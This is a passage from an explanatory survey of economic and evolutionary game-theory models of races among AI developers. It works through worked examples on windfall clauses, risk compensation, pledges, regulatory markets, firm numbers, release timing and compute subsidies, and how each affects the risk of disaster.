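- (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d) for a loser.

Everyone gets the same satisfaction from the donation, so it drops out of the difference between winning and losing, which shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e. A developer's choice depends on this difference relative to the value of winning. The game is therefore the 2013 game with enmity reduced to

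e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Suppose two developers with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 pledge half the prize, and d = 0.2. A successful winner gets 0.9 and the loser gets 0.65. The difference of 0.25, divided by 0.9, gives an effective enmity of 0.28. With public information, a leader ahead by 0.1 raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.36. Averaged over all capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 0.73 to 0.53, and each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If they pledge the whole prize, nobody gains by winning, the risk falls to zero, and each developer gets 0.8.

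Before developers know their capabilities, they are willing to sign away the whole prize if 1 − d is at least their expected payoff without the clause. In this example, d can be as high as 0.8. They would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's success, because disaster is probable without the clause. In the main example of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, μ is 2 and the race is much safer even without the clause, so d can be no higher than about 0.42. Developers will give up more to escape a more dangerous race. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no developer can be the only one bound by it.

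The paper also concludes that developers would rarely want to leave the clause after learning everyone's capabilities. It argues that developers who know their capabilities could often agree on a new clause, but this doesn't mean that the leader would keep the old one. The paper's own inequalities support the conclusion only for dangerous races. A leader prefers a pledge of the whole prize to no clause if 1 − d is at least the safety level it would have chosen anyway. At μ = 0.4 and d = 0.2, this condition always holds. At μ = 2, it fails whenever the lead exceeds 0.4, which happens in 64 percent of races. The leaders who would want to leave are those whose risk of disaster without the clause is below 20 percent, so the clause is least reliable in the races that are already safest.

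A more serious problem is that once its AI has worked, the winner has already benefited from everyone's caution and would gain by keeping the money. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that such a firm might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. If rivals expect the winner to default, they will mind losing as much as before, and the race will be just as bad. The model assumes that the winner pays, and the paper leaves open how to enforce payment. The model also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize, which is easier to imagine for profits than for military superiority.

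### When cheaper safety makes developers faster

Technical research could make precautions cheaper without any contract. Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe examined this possibility in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a research group, built a web application that lets users change the model's parameters and compare the outcomes. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains the central result (SPT stands for safety-performance trade-off).

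Each developer in the model chooses a point on a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But each further gain in performance now reduces safety by less, so competing developers choose more performance. Economists call this response risk compensation, and it can cancel some or all of the safety improvement.

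The 2013 game is simpler than the trade-off model, but it can show what the outcome depends on. Two developers with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.4 who know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose a discovery halves the delay that precautions cause. Cutting safety by 0.01 now adds only 0.005 to a developer's score, so there is less reason to cut. Safety doubles to 0.8, and the risk falls from 0.60 to 0.20. The developers go exactly as fast as before, so they don't offset any of the safety gain by speeding up.

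Now suppose the discovery instead halves the danger of haste, so that each unit of safety given up adds twice as much speed. Unlike faster precautions, this raises a reckless developer's top speed. If the developers kept their old speed, their safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.7. But cutting safety by 0.01 now adds 0.02 to the score, so the equilibrium safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.80.

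Modeling Cooperation regard an increase in total risk as unlikely in practice. In their model, it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins. They also describe cases in which better safety technology does reduce risk:

- The improvement doesn't extend to higher-performing systems.
- Only the leader gets it.
- The leader is already at a performance boundary, where going faster is prohibitively expensive, and the laggard gets the improvement.

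If all developers are at the boundary, they cannot trade the extra safety for more speed, so the whole improvement remains. Oddly, safety research may therefore help most when developers care little about safety, because they are already going as fast as they can. More careful developers can still speed up, so small improvements may bring no benefit until safety is easy enough to achieve that they reach the boundary too.

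All of this can happen without competition. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum essay, considers a single developer that chooses a capability C after others have done an amount S of safety work. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is exp(−C/S), and success is worth C + k, where k is the difference in value between life without the AI and a catastrophe. The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k.

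If k is 0, the developer raises C in step with S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work others do. If k is 1, the developer leaves the technology alone and runs no risk until it is safe enough to be worth using. After that, if safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 percent. If C can't go above 1, however, the same doubling raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 percent.

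The essay's example is aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Later improvements made flying much safer because passengers have little to gain from reckless flying. Racing drivers are different, since a bit more speed can win the race, and the evidence for risk compensation is especially strong among them. AI developers resemble racing drivers if a small advantage in capability is still worth a lot to them. The essay suggests that training AI on human feedback may have made labs comfortable with releasing more capable models, but leaves the size of this effect open. In related work, *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to minimise its risks, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines whether subsidies and the price of computing power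 can make a race safer.

### Who enters the race

All these models take the number of developers as given. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) instead ask who would compete at all, using an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. If research costs 20 and the prize is worth 100, a developer needs at least a one-in-five chance of winning to break even, so at most five equally matched developers would enter. Doubling the prize raises that limit to ten, and doubling the cost as well returns it to five.

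Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams would take part, and that a race for artificial general intelligence would probably never have many entrants because the research is so demanding. They also find that a prize for an intermediate result makes it more likely that someone reaches the final goal. They recommend taxes on AI, which reduce what a winner can keep, and public procurement, which can reward cooperation. But as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out, the developers in their model don't choose a safety level, so the model can't show whether teams would be more careful if there were fewer of them.

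## Evolutionary models of safe and unsafe developers

Developers in the models so far work out their best choice from what they know about their rivals. In the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, each developer instead follows a simple habit, such as taking every precaution or none, and occasionally copies a developer that earns more. The model shows at what levels of risk careful habits spread or die out.

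### Copying instead of calculating

These models use evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain contests between animals. An animal inherits its way of fighting rather than choosing it by reasoning about its opponent, and ways that lead to more offspring become more common. Han (2022) stresses in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* that a strategy's success depends on what everyone else is doing, so that success can change as the population changes.

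Among developers, copying takes the place of inheritance. From time to time, a developer compares its payoff with that of another and adopts the other's strategy with probability

1/(1 + exp[−β × (the other's payoff − its own)]).

β measures how strongly payoffs influence copying. If β is 0.1, a developer copies another that earns 10 more with probability 0.73, and one that earns 30 more with probability 0.95. It may also copy one that earns less. Developers very rarely try a strategy at random, so the population of 100 spends nearly all its time with everyone using the same strategy, until one tried at random happens to take over.

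A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the definition doesn't specify which one rational players will reach. An evolutionary model can be used to predict which outcome will be most common, because its copying process determines the share of time the population spends in each state where everyone uses the same strategy.

### The rules of the race

Developers race in pairs, and each race is W steps long. In every round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs c and moves it one step, or ignores them, which costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s > 1. The two share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that ignored safety throughout then loses everything with probability p_r.

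Han and colleagues use a prize of 10,000, 100 steps, b = 4 and c = 1. With s = 1.5, a disaster probability of 0.6 and nobody checking for shortcuts, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, two safe developers split a prize worth 100 per round. Each also earns 2 from the market and spends 1 on precautions, for a total of 51. An unsafe developer beats a safe one by finishing 1.5 times as fast, so the prize is worth 150 per round to it. Market income of 2.4 raises this to 152.4, but a 60 percent chance of losing everything reduces the expected payoff to about 61.

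Developers can also follow a conditionally safe strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. Such strategies are known for sustaining cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but they hardly help here, because an unsafe developer gains half a step in the first round and its conditionally safe rival never recovers it.

### The two thresholds

If the prize is large, b and c hardly matter, and the prize per round, B/W, can serve as the unit. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones get (1 − p_r)s/2 each. Safety is therefore better for the developers jointly if

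p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe development is more likely than unsafe development to take over a population if it has the higher payoff when developers are evenly split between the two. Game theorists call such a strategy risk-dominant. The even split matters because a population moving from all safe to all unsafe passes through every mixture, and the payoff differences along the way average out to the difference at half and half.

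In that mixture, a safe developer gets 1/2 against a safe rival and almost nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r)s against a safe rival and (1 − p_r)s/2 against an unsafe one. Adding up each pair, safety does better if 1/2 is greater than 3(1 − p_r)s/2, which gives

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, the same values Han and colleagues report. Without the large-prize shortcut, the payoffs in the example give 0.34 and 0.78.

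Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone. Developers in this zone would all earn more if everyone developed safely, but unsafe development takes over. The innovation zone lies below this range, where everyone gains from unsafe development, and the compliance zone lies above it, where safe development spreads without intervention.

The dilemma zone contains two games, because a lone unsafe developer among safe ones gains only if (1 − p_r)s is more than 1/2. When s = 1.5, this is true as long as the risk p_r is below about 0.67.

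| Disaster probability | Better for developers jointly | Nash equilibria | What copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Safe | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Safe | All safe, all unsafe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | All safe, all unsafe | Safe |

When the risk is 0.67 or higher, the race is a stag hunt. At a risk of 0.7, no developer gains by becoming unsafe when all the others are safe, but safe development has the higher payoff only while more than about four in five developers practise it. Developers that could reason and talk to each other might stay at the safe equilibrium, but a population of imitators is likely to leave it.

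### Can regulation do harm?

At a risk of 0.1, developers in the example earn 69 each if all are unsafe and 51 if all are safe. Forcing them to be safe would reduce each developer's income by about a quarter, which is why Han and colleagues warn against regulating before anyone knows which zone a race is in. A rule would change little in the compliance zone, so the case for regulation depends on the race being in the dilemma zone.

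The warning depends on how the model counts time. Payoffs are averaged per round, so an industry that finishes 1.5 times as fast earns 1.5 times as much prize per round, as if a new race with an equal prize began whenever one ended. That may be reasonable for a series of products. If there is only one race and finishing early has no value, two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but might lose it. Safety is then jointly better at any risk above zero, but it spreads only when the risk is above 0.67. The innovation zone disappears, and the dilemma zone runs from 0 to 0.67. Real developers would put some value on finishing early. If that value rises less than in proportion to speed, the threshold for a single prize lies between these two cases.

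The zones also change if the prize is far away. With a million steps instead of 100, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so developers mostly care about market income. In the example, they jointly do better by being unsafe up to a risk of 0.5, but conditionally safe developers already prevail against unsafe ones from a risk of 0.25. Han and colleagues therefore conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

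That gap of 0.25 to 0.5 results partly from how the payoff table assigns risk. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe rival takes shortcuts in every round but the first, yet the table gives it no risk of disaster, apparently because it loses the race and only winners are at risk. If its own shortcuts endangered it, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would close. Monitoring can open a similar gap. If customers discover half of all shortcuts and refuse the product for that round, precautions spread at any level of risk, even though the developers would jointly earn more by taking shortcuts when the risk is below 0.33.

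### A handful of large firms

The assumption that developers copy each other is most plausible when there are many similar developers and plenty of past results to learn from. A firm can see that a rival has grown after cutting its testing, but it can't see how a race for a decisive prize ends until one has ended, and by then there may be nobody left to apply the lesson. Large firms also employ people to anticipate what rivals will do. But firms that don't know the odds may well follow whoever seems to be ahead, and the model allows for errors in doing so. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) fitted a version of the model to people's choices and found that weak imitation with a lot of random behaviour matched them best.

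The threshold of 0.78 assumes a large population. With only five developers that meet in pairs, it rises to 0.85 under the same copying rule, and with two, safety practically never spreads. Imitators compare earnings, and an unsafe developer that beats a safe one almost always earns more than its rival, even if both would have done better by being safe.

The threshold is higher still if several developers compete in a single race. Safe developers then win only if every one of them is safe, because one unsafe rival is enough to take the prize. For N developers, Han and colleagues find that safety spreads if

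p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H × s),

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. For two developers this is the earlier formula. For five, at s = 1.5, the threshold is 0.94. The level at which safety becomes jointly better stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone takes up most of the scale.

### Penalties and rewards

In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, a safe developer can punish a rival that has just acted unsafely. The punishment, which could be reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, slows both developers.

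If each penalty reduces both developers' speeds by the same amount k, an unsafe developer still beats the punisher, but at speed s − k instead of s. Repeating the calculation for an even mixture gives a threshold of about 1 − 1/(3s − 2k). At s = 1.5, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.60. If k is as large as s, neither developer makes any progress, and punishers spread throughout the dilemma zone. So a penalty can work even if it hurts the punisher as much as its target, whereas in most social dilemmas punishment helps only when it does the punisher little harm.

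Punishment causes a problem when it slows the punisher much less than the target. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the target's by 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its unsafe rival at 0.5. Safe developers then win these races, and punishers spread even if unsafe development carries no risk. The paper calls the result over-regulation, because developers end up safe in the innovation zone, where they would all have earned more by being unsafe.

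Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding developer slows itself down to speed up safe partners, which helps only if the partner gains more than the giver loses. In one example, the giver loses 1.5 and the partner gains 3, and the threshold for rewarders to spread falls to 0.44. But rewarders stay rare because ordinary safe developers do better by taking the help without giving any. The population cycles from unsafe to rewarding to safe and back to unsafe. The paper recommends rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high, since penalties usually suppress unsafe development more effectively in the dilemma zone.

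### Voluntary commitments

A regulator that can't tell which zone it is in might let developers sort themselves. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, let two developers pledge to be safe before they race. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a penalty. There are five strategies:

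- Pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner that breaks it.
- Pledge and keep the pledge, but leave punishing to others.
- Pledge and cheat.
- Refuse to pledge and be openly unsafe.
- Refuse to pledge but be safe anyway.

Openly unsafe developers dominate at low risk. Pledgers that punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that are safe without a pledge dominate at higher risks. In each zone, this outcome is jointly best for the developers.

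Pledging works because pledgers in the first two groups are unsafe themselves when a rival refuses to pledge, so refusing no longer brings an easy win. At a risk of 0.6, an openly unsafe developer and a pledger each get 31 per round when they meet. Two pledgers get 51 each, less any cost of making the pledge, so pledging has the higher average payoff. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers get 69 each, and pledging loses its advantage. Ignoring the cost of pledging, pledgers start to gain on openly unsafe developers at a risk of exactly 1 − 1/s, which is also where safety becomes better for the two developers jointly.

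If penalties are weak or hurt those who impose them, cheats survive and the pledge loses some of its value. Punishment by an outside institution can produce similar results. The model assumes that a partner can detect a broken pledge and respond during the race. That is easier than collecting a promised share of the prize from a winner, which is the weak point of the windfall clause. But the threat to race recklessly against anyone who won't sign makes sense only because a disaster in the model hurts only the developer that causes it. If a disaster could destroy both developers, signatories would be risking their own survival to discipline a rival.

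### Unequal networks

In the original model, all developers are alike, and each can race against or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* puts developers on networks where they race against and copy only their neighbours. On a grid where each developer has four or eight neighbours, the results barely change. On a scale-free network, where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have many, unsafe development becomes rarer and the dilemma zone shrinks, though it doesn't disappear. The effect is larger when a developer's neighbours tend to be connected to each other.

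A developer's payoff in these simulations is the sum over all its races, so hubs tend to earn the most and their neighbours copy them. A safe hub therefore soon races against safe rivals and earns more, while an unsafe hub makes its neighbours unsafe and lowers its own payoff. When the researchers divided each payoff by the number of neighbours, the benefit of the unequal network almost disappeared.

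They also fixed some developers as permanently safe, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. This cut unsafe development sharply in the dilemma zone and much less in the innovation zone, so a regulator unsure of the risk might start with the hubs. In long races, however, one permanently safe developer out of 1,000, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where haste would have brought greater benefits.

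Developers in the network model differ only in how many rivals they have. They all have the same speed advantage, safety cost, disaster risk and prize per race. They are also equally capable, whereas differences in capability are central to the 2013 model. A hub with 50 neighbours competes for 50 prizes, which could describe a company active in many markets but not a contest for one decisive technology. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that a few dominant AI companies would be careful with such a technology.

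### Paying the inspectors

Developers may also respond to regulators. Clark and Hadfield (2019) proposed regulatory markets, in which the government sets safety targets and companies must hire licensed private regulators to show that they meet them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds such regulators to the race. A regulator can invest in good detection or save the money and detect nothing. Developers see which the regulator has done before they act, so one strategy open to them is to be safe only when the regulator can catch unsafe developers. An unsafe developer that is caught has to slow down.

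A regulator can make safe development spread by catching only about one unsafe developer in four, assuming the payoffs of the original race, a disaster risk of 0.6 and a complete stop for anyone caught.

Getting regulators to invest is harder. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch doesn't work, because a good regulator deters its clients from being unsafe, catches nobody and can't recover its costs. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government always pays regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have found. A regulator then earns money for clients it has deterred. The government still has to discover what regulators missed, so it needs its own inspectors. Overly generous payments also bring back over-regulation when risk is low, which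 Bova and colleagues accept only if AI would do a lot of damage to outsiders.

### A disaster that harms only the careless

These models mostly leave out damage to outsiders. The paper on penalties and rewards defends treating a disaster as the developer's private loss by contrasting AI with climate change, where everyone shares the loss, and argues that AI risk falls more on individual developers or users. But users have no payoff in the model, so it leaves out their losses too.

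In Han and colleagues' version where a disaster spreads to a safe rival, the thresholds for a large prize stay the same, but this is less reassuring than it seems. In the example, a safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 per round left to lose, because the winner has taken the prize. In terms of the 2013 model, enmity is almost 1, since a rival's success leaves a developer about as badly off as a disaster would. No developer in the model can therefore prefer losing safely to risking a catastrophe.

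A shared disaster changes the thresholds if each unsafe developer adds its own risk. Suppose that two unsafe developers each independently cause a disaster with probability p_r, and that either disaster ruins both. Both then survive with probability (1 − p_r)². At s = 1.5, safety becomes jointly better when p_r exceeds 0.18 instead of 0.33, and it spreads when p_r exceeds 0.71 instead of 0.78. Shared danger therefore makes developers slightly more careful, but it widens the range of risks in which they stay unsafe even though safety would be jointly better.

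Harm to the public can justify regulation at still lower risks. At a private risk of 0.2, the original model is in the innovation zone, and two unsafe developers together gain about 13 percent of a prize more per race than two safe ones would in the same time. If one race in five ends in a disaster, the harm to outsiders outweighs that gain when each disaster does them damage worth more than two-thirds of the prize. An accident that killed people on a large scale would do many times that much harm, so the advice to leave developers alone at low risk applies only to failures that mostly harm the company itself.

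## Models of how the number of firms affects safety

Governments influence how many firms build advanced AI when they approve a merger, subsidise a newcomer or hand out computing power. Competition policy normally treats an extra firm as good for the public because it brings lower prices and new ideas. Researchers have used several economic models to study whether an extra firm is also good for safety. The results depend mostly on where the new firm's resources come from and who suffers if something goes wrong.

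### Speed and safety from the same budget

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm in the race to AGI splits limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

In a simple model of a race, a firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed. With two equal firms, a firm that goes 1 percent faster raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent, because it already accounts for half of the total. With ten equal firms, it raises its chance by about 0.9 percent. A firm therefore gains more from speed when it has more rivals, whereas extra safety raises the value of winning by the same proportion however many rivals it has.

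Suppose also that the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability f, the fraction of its resources that it put into speed, and that a disaster leaves every firm with nothing. A firm whose rivals' fractions add up to F expects a payoff of f(1 − f)/(f + F). If each of n firms chooses its best reply to the others, they all choose

f = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The probability of disaster is 0.33 with two firms, 0.40 with three, 0.44 with five and 0.47 with ten, so the third firm adds far more risk than the tenth. Gan treats this competitive neglect of safety as a familiar mechanism and focuses on measuring its size.

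### Racing towards something the firm expects to be bad

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

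As an invented example, suppose that success is worth 10 to the winner, every firm, including those that stayed out, loses 30 in a disaster, and the probability of disaster is 30 percent.

- A firm that builds AGI with no rivals expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. It would get 0 by not building, so it doesn't build.
- If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects −0.3 × 30 = −9.
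- If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it still expects to lose 9 from a disaster, but it also has half a chance of a prize worth 7 on average. Its total is −5.5, so it joins.

The expected loss of 9 is the same in the second and third cases, so it cancels out when the firm compares them. The firm would join even if its entry raised the risk of disaster from 30 to almost 40 percent. Both firms end up with −5.5, although each would have got 0 if neither had built. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same cancellation in a race between geopolitical rivals.

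In a patent race like Loury's, hurrying increases a firm's chance of beating its rivals to the prize, but the firm might still hesitate because hurrying also makes an event worth −2 arrive sooner. If the firm discounts the future at 5 percent a year, hurrying is worthwhile when its rivals together have more than about a 1.4 percent chance per year of finishing.

With the same payoffs, AGI is worth having only if the probability of disaster is at most 25 percent. A few firms may take enough care to stay below that threshold. As more firms enter, they move resources into speed until the risk exceeds it, and by then each firm has rivals it can't stop.

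This could explain why the head of an AI company would warn of catastrophe while investing billions. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such a firm may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up. But a firm that expected to profit from AGI, and talked about danger for other reasons, would also race, so the investment alone doesn't show what a firm believes. The argument also assumes that a disaster would harm firms that stay out of the race. In the main evolutionary models, a disaster harms only the firm that causes it, so a firm could get 0 by staying out, and none would race for a payoff of −2.

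### More resources, fewer firms and binding promises

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical market size, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. One likely reason is that firms in a market above the critical size benefit from delaying AGI. When every firm has ample resources and moves fast, one firm's restraint delays AGI very little, so the firm gives up that restraint.

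Limits on computing power therefore do not always help. Dziuda suggests that governments could instead limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. If a government misjudged which side of the critical size it was on, its spending would increase risk.

A firm can also make the race safer by committing itself to caution, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. If one of the two firms in the stripped-down race binds itself to put 25 percent of its resources into speed instead of 33, the other firm's best reply is to drop to 31 percent, and the probability of disaster falls from 0.33 to 0.28. Both firms gain, but the committed firm gains less than 1 percent and its rival about 15 percent, so each would rather the other made the commitment. The commitment has to be binding, because the committed firm would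 gain by speeding up again once its rival had slowed down.

Another option is a public project that puts safety first, which the Harris School of Public Policy says could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. In the stripped-down race, adding an ordinary third firm raises the risk to 0.40, while adding an equally large public project that puts only 10 percent of its resources into speed leaves it at about 0.33. The private firms become slightly less careful in this example because they face one more rival, so the project could encourage caution only through something the example omits, such as the value of delay. The project also wins only about one race in eight, which limits how much its own caution can help.

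### Choosing when to release

Firms also compete over when to release an AI they have already built. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this problem with two firms and two periods.

Each firm's AI is unsafe with probability λ. A safe AI earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs its maker L in damages. A firm that releases in the first period finds out whether its AI is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run a test, which detects an unsafe AI with probability β and never flags a safe one. Firms that release together split the market. If a firm releases first and its AI proves safe, it keeps a share k, more than half the market, when its rival follows.

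Suppose that λ is 0.55, L is 1, k is 0.8 and the test is perfect. An early release loses 0.10 on average, so if the firms coordinated to maximise their joint profit, both would wait. But if they compete, going first gives a firm 80 percent of the later market instead of 50 percent when both AIs turn out to be safe, so the head start is worth 0.3 times the probability that both are safe.

If the two AIs have nothing in common, that probability is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20, and the head start is worth 0.06, which is too little to justify releasing early alone. But if the rival is releasing early, a firm that joins it shares both the market and the expected loss. Its own expected loss is then only 0.05, and it denies the rival a head start worth 0.06. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release early because each expects the other to. Choi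 and colleagues attribute the second to "fear of missing out".

Suppose that the AIs are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. The probability that both are safe rises to 0.45, the head start is worth 0.135, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. Similarity makes a race more likely because a firm whose AI works can expect its rival's to work too, and so expects competition. Choi and colleagues think this matters in practice because many AI systems are built on a few underlying models.

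### When firms wait for someone else to go first

Similarity can also have the opposite effect. If the AIs are alike and the tests are imperfect, each firm can learn from its rival's release whether its own product is safe.

Suppose λ is 0.6, the test detects three-quarters of unsafe AIs, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to earn 0.04 over the two periods, while the firm that watches expects 0.16. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects 0.07. So both wait, although their combined expected earnings would be 0.20 instead of 0.14 if one of them released early.

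Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only for maximizing the firms' joint profits. With the same numbers, society is better off if both firms wait, provided that the harm from an unsafe AI in a period is more than about 1.2 times the benefit from a safe one. Choi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for any sufficiently large harm, unless the second period counts for much more than the first.

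A single firm can also release too early. If an unsafe AI does harm D to society and a safe one brings consumers a benefit of C for each unit of profit, the right level of damages is

L = D/(1 + C).

If consumers gain twice as much as the firm earns, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. Full liability would make the firm too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. This rule is hard to apply to the worst disasters, since no firm can pay more than it owns.

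Making firms pay damages doesn't stop them competing for a head start. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest public support for AI models that anyone can download, which would weaken the first mover's advantage. They also suggest giving academics wider access to computing power, which would encourage different approaches. These measures could conflict if everyone builds on the same free model. Where neither is enough, Choi and colleagues favour direct regulation based on risk.

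### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, looks at firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's performance is p = BXₚ^β, where Xₚ is the computing power it uses for performance. Its safety is

s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ),

where Xₛ is the computing power it uses for safety. B and A measure how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β how well each grows with more computing power. The number θ measures how much harder better performance makes it to be safe. A firm avoids causing a disaster with odds of s to 1, and its chance of winning is its share of total performance.

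If α and β are both 0.5 and a firm quadruples both kinds of spending, its performance doubles. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent if θ is 0.5, don't change if θ is 1, and fall by half if θ is 2. For two identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price for computing power increases safety exactly when θ is larger than α/β, which is also when a firm that scales up both kinds of spending by the same factor becomes less safe.

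The government may be able to charge firms different prices for computing power. If it subsidises one firm heavily enough, the probability of disaster falls almost to zero, because no other firm can compete and the subsidised firm can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy may have the opposite effect and intensify the race. The result for a heavy subsidy assumes that the firm gains nothing from having a better AI sooner. If it does, it may keep trying to improve its AI quickly after its rivals have fallen behind.

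When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive firm is better than subsidising the laggard, since a larger lead relieves the pressure on the leader. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither firm is better than giving either one a moderate subsidy. If one firm considers a disaster worse than the other does, subsidising that more careful firm can backfire, because its reckless rival may cut more corners. Subsidising the reckless firm can be safer, because it no longer has to hurry and the careful firm won't cut as many corners to keep up.

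These findings come from computing equilibria for many combinations of parameter values, without a general proof. Jensen and colleagues also assume that firms can't enter or leave, which matters for a subsidy meant to leave competitors unable to compete.

### Does another firm make disaster more likely?

| Model | A new firm's resources | Whom a disaster harms | Effect of another firm |
|---|---|---|---|
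| Armstrong and colleagues | A random capability of its own | All developers | Usually more risk, sometimes less |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A share of a fixed pool | All firms | More risk |
| Choi and colleagues | None needed; firms choose only when to release | The firm responsible and the public | Earlier or later release |
| *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* | Computing power it buys | All firms | Depends on θ |

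The clearest case for more firms raising the risk comes from assuming a fixed pool, in which the industry's total resources stay the same as the number of firms changes. A real entrant usually brings new money. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* has equations that imply it may also cause the other firms to spend less. Suppose that only the winner can cause a disaster, that firms lose only the prize if one happens, and that the risk is 10 percent with two firms. With α and β at 0.5, going from two firms to ten raises the risk to 14 percent if θ is 0.5, but leaves it at about 10 percent if θ is 2. Each firm still puts a larger share of its computing power into performance, but it buys much less computing power because its chance of winning is smaller, and a less powerful AI is easier to make safe.

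The risk also depends on whether firms that lose the race can cause disasters. If ten firms each have a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the risk is 10 percent when only the winner's AI can cause one. When each firm's AI can cause one independently, the risk is about 65 percent, even though the firms are no more careless. Mergers then reduce risk simply by reducing the number of dangerous projects.

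These results don't show that a monopoly would be best. In the main version of Choi and colleagues' model, competition doesn't lower prices, and Jensen and colleagues' model has no consumers, so neither accounts for the higher prices the public might pay when rivals disappear. A merger within one country also leaves foreign competitors in the race. Choi and colleagues note that if hospitals, banks and government agencies all depend on one company's AI, a single flaw could disrupt them all at once, but their model doesn't include this danger.

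## Dynamic models in which developers can slow down or stop

Developers that act repeatedly can wait until they understand a technology better, and they can slow down when a rival does. A promise of restraint may then hold without an outside authority to enforce it, because a developer that breaks it can expect its rivals to abandon restraint too. How well this works depends on how quickly developers notice a breach and how much they trust each other.

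### Waiting until a technology is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of rising a level in each period. A state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3 the danger is gone, so waiting makes a state safer but gives its rival time to win. Enmity has the same meaning as in the 2013 model.

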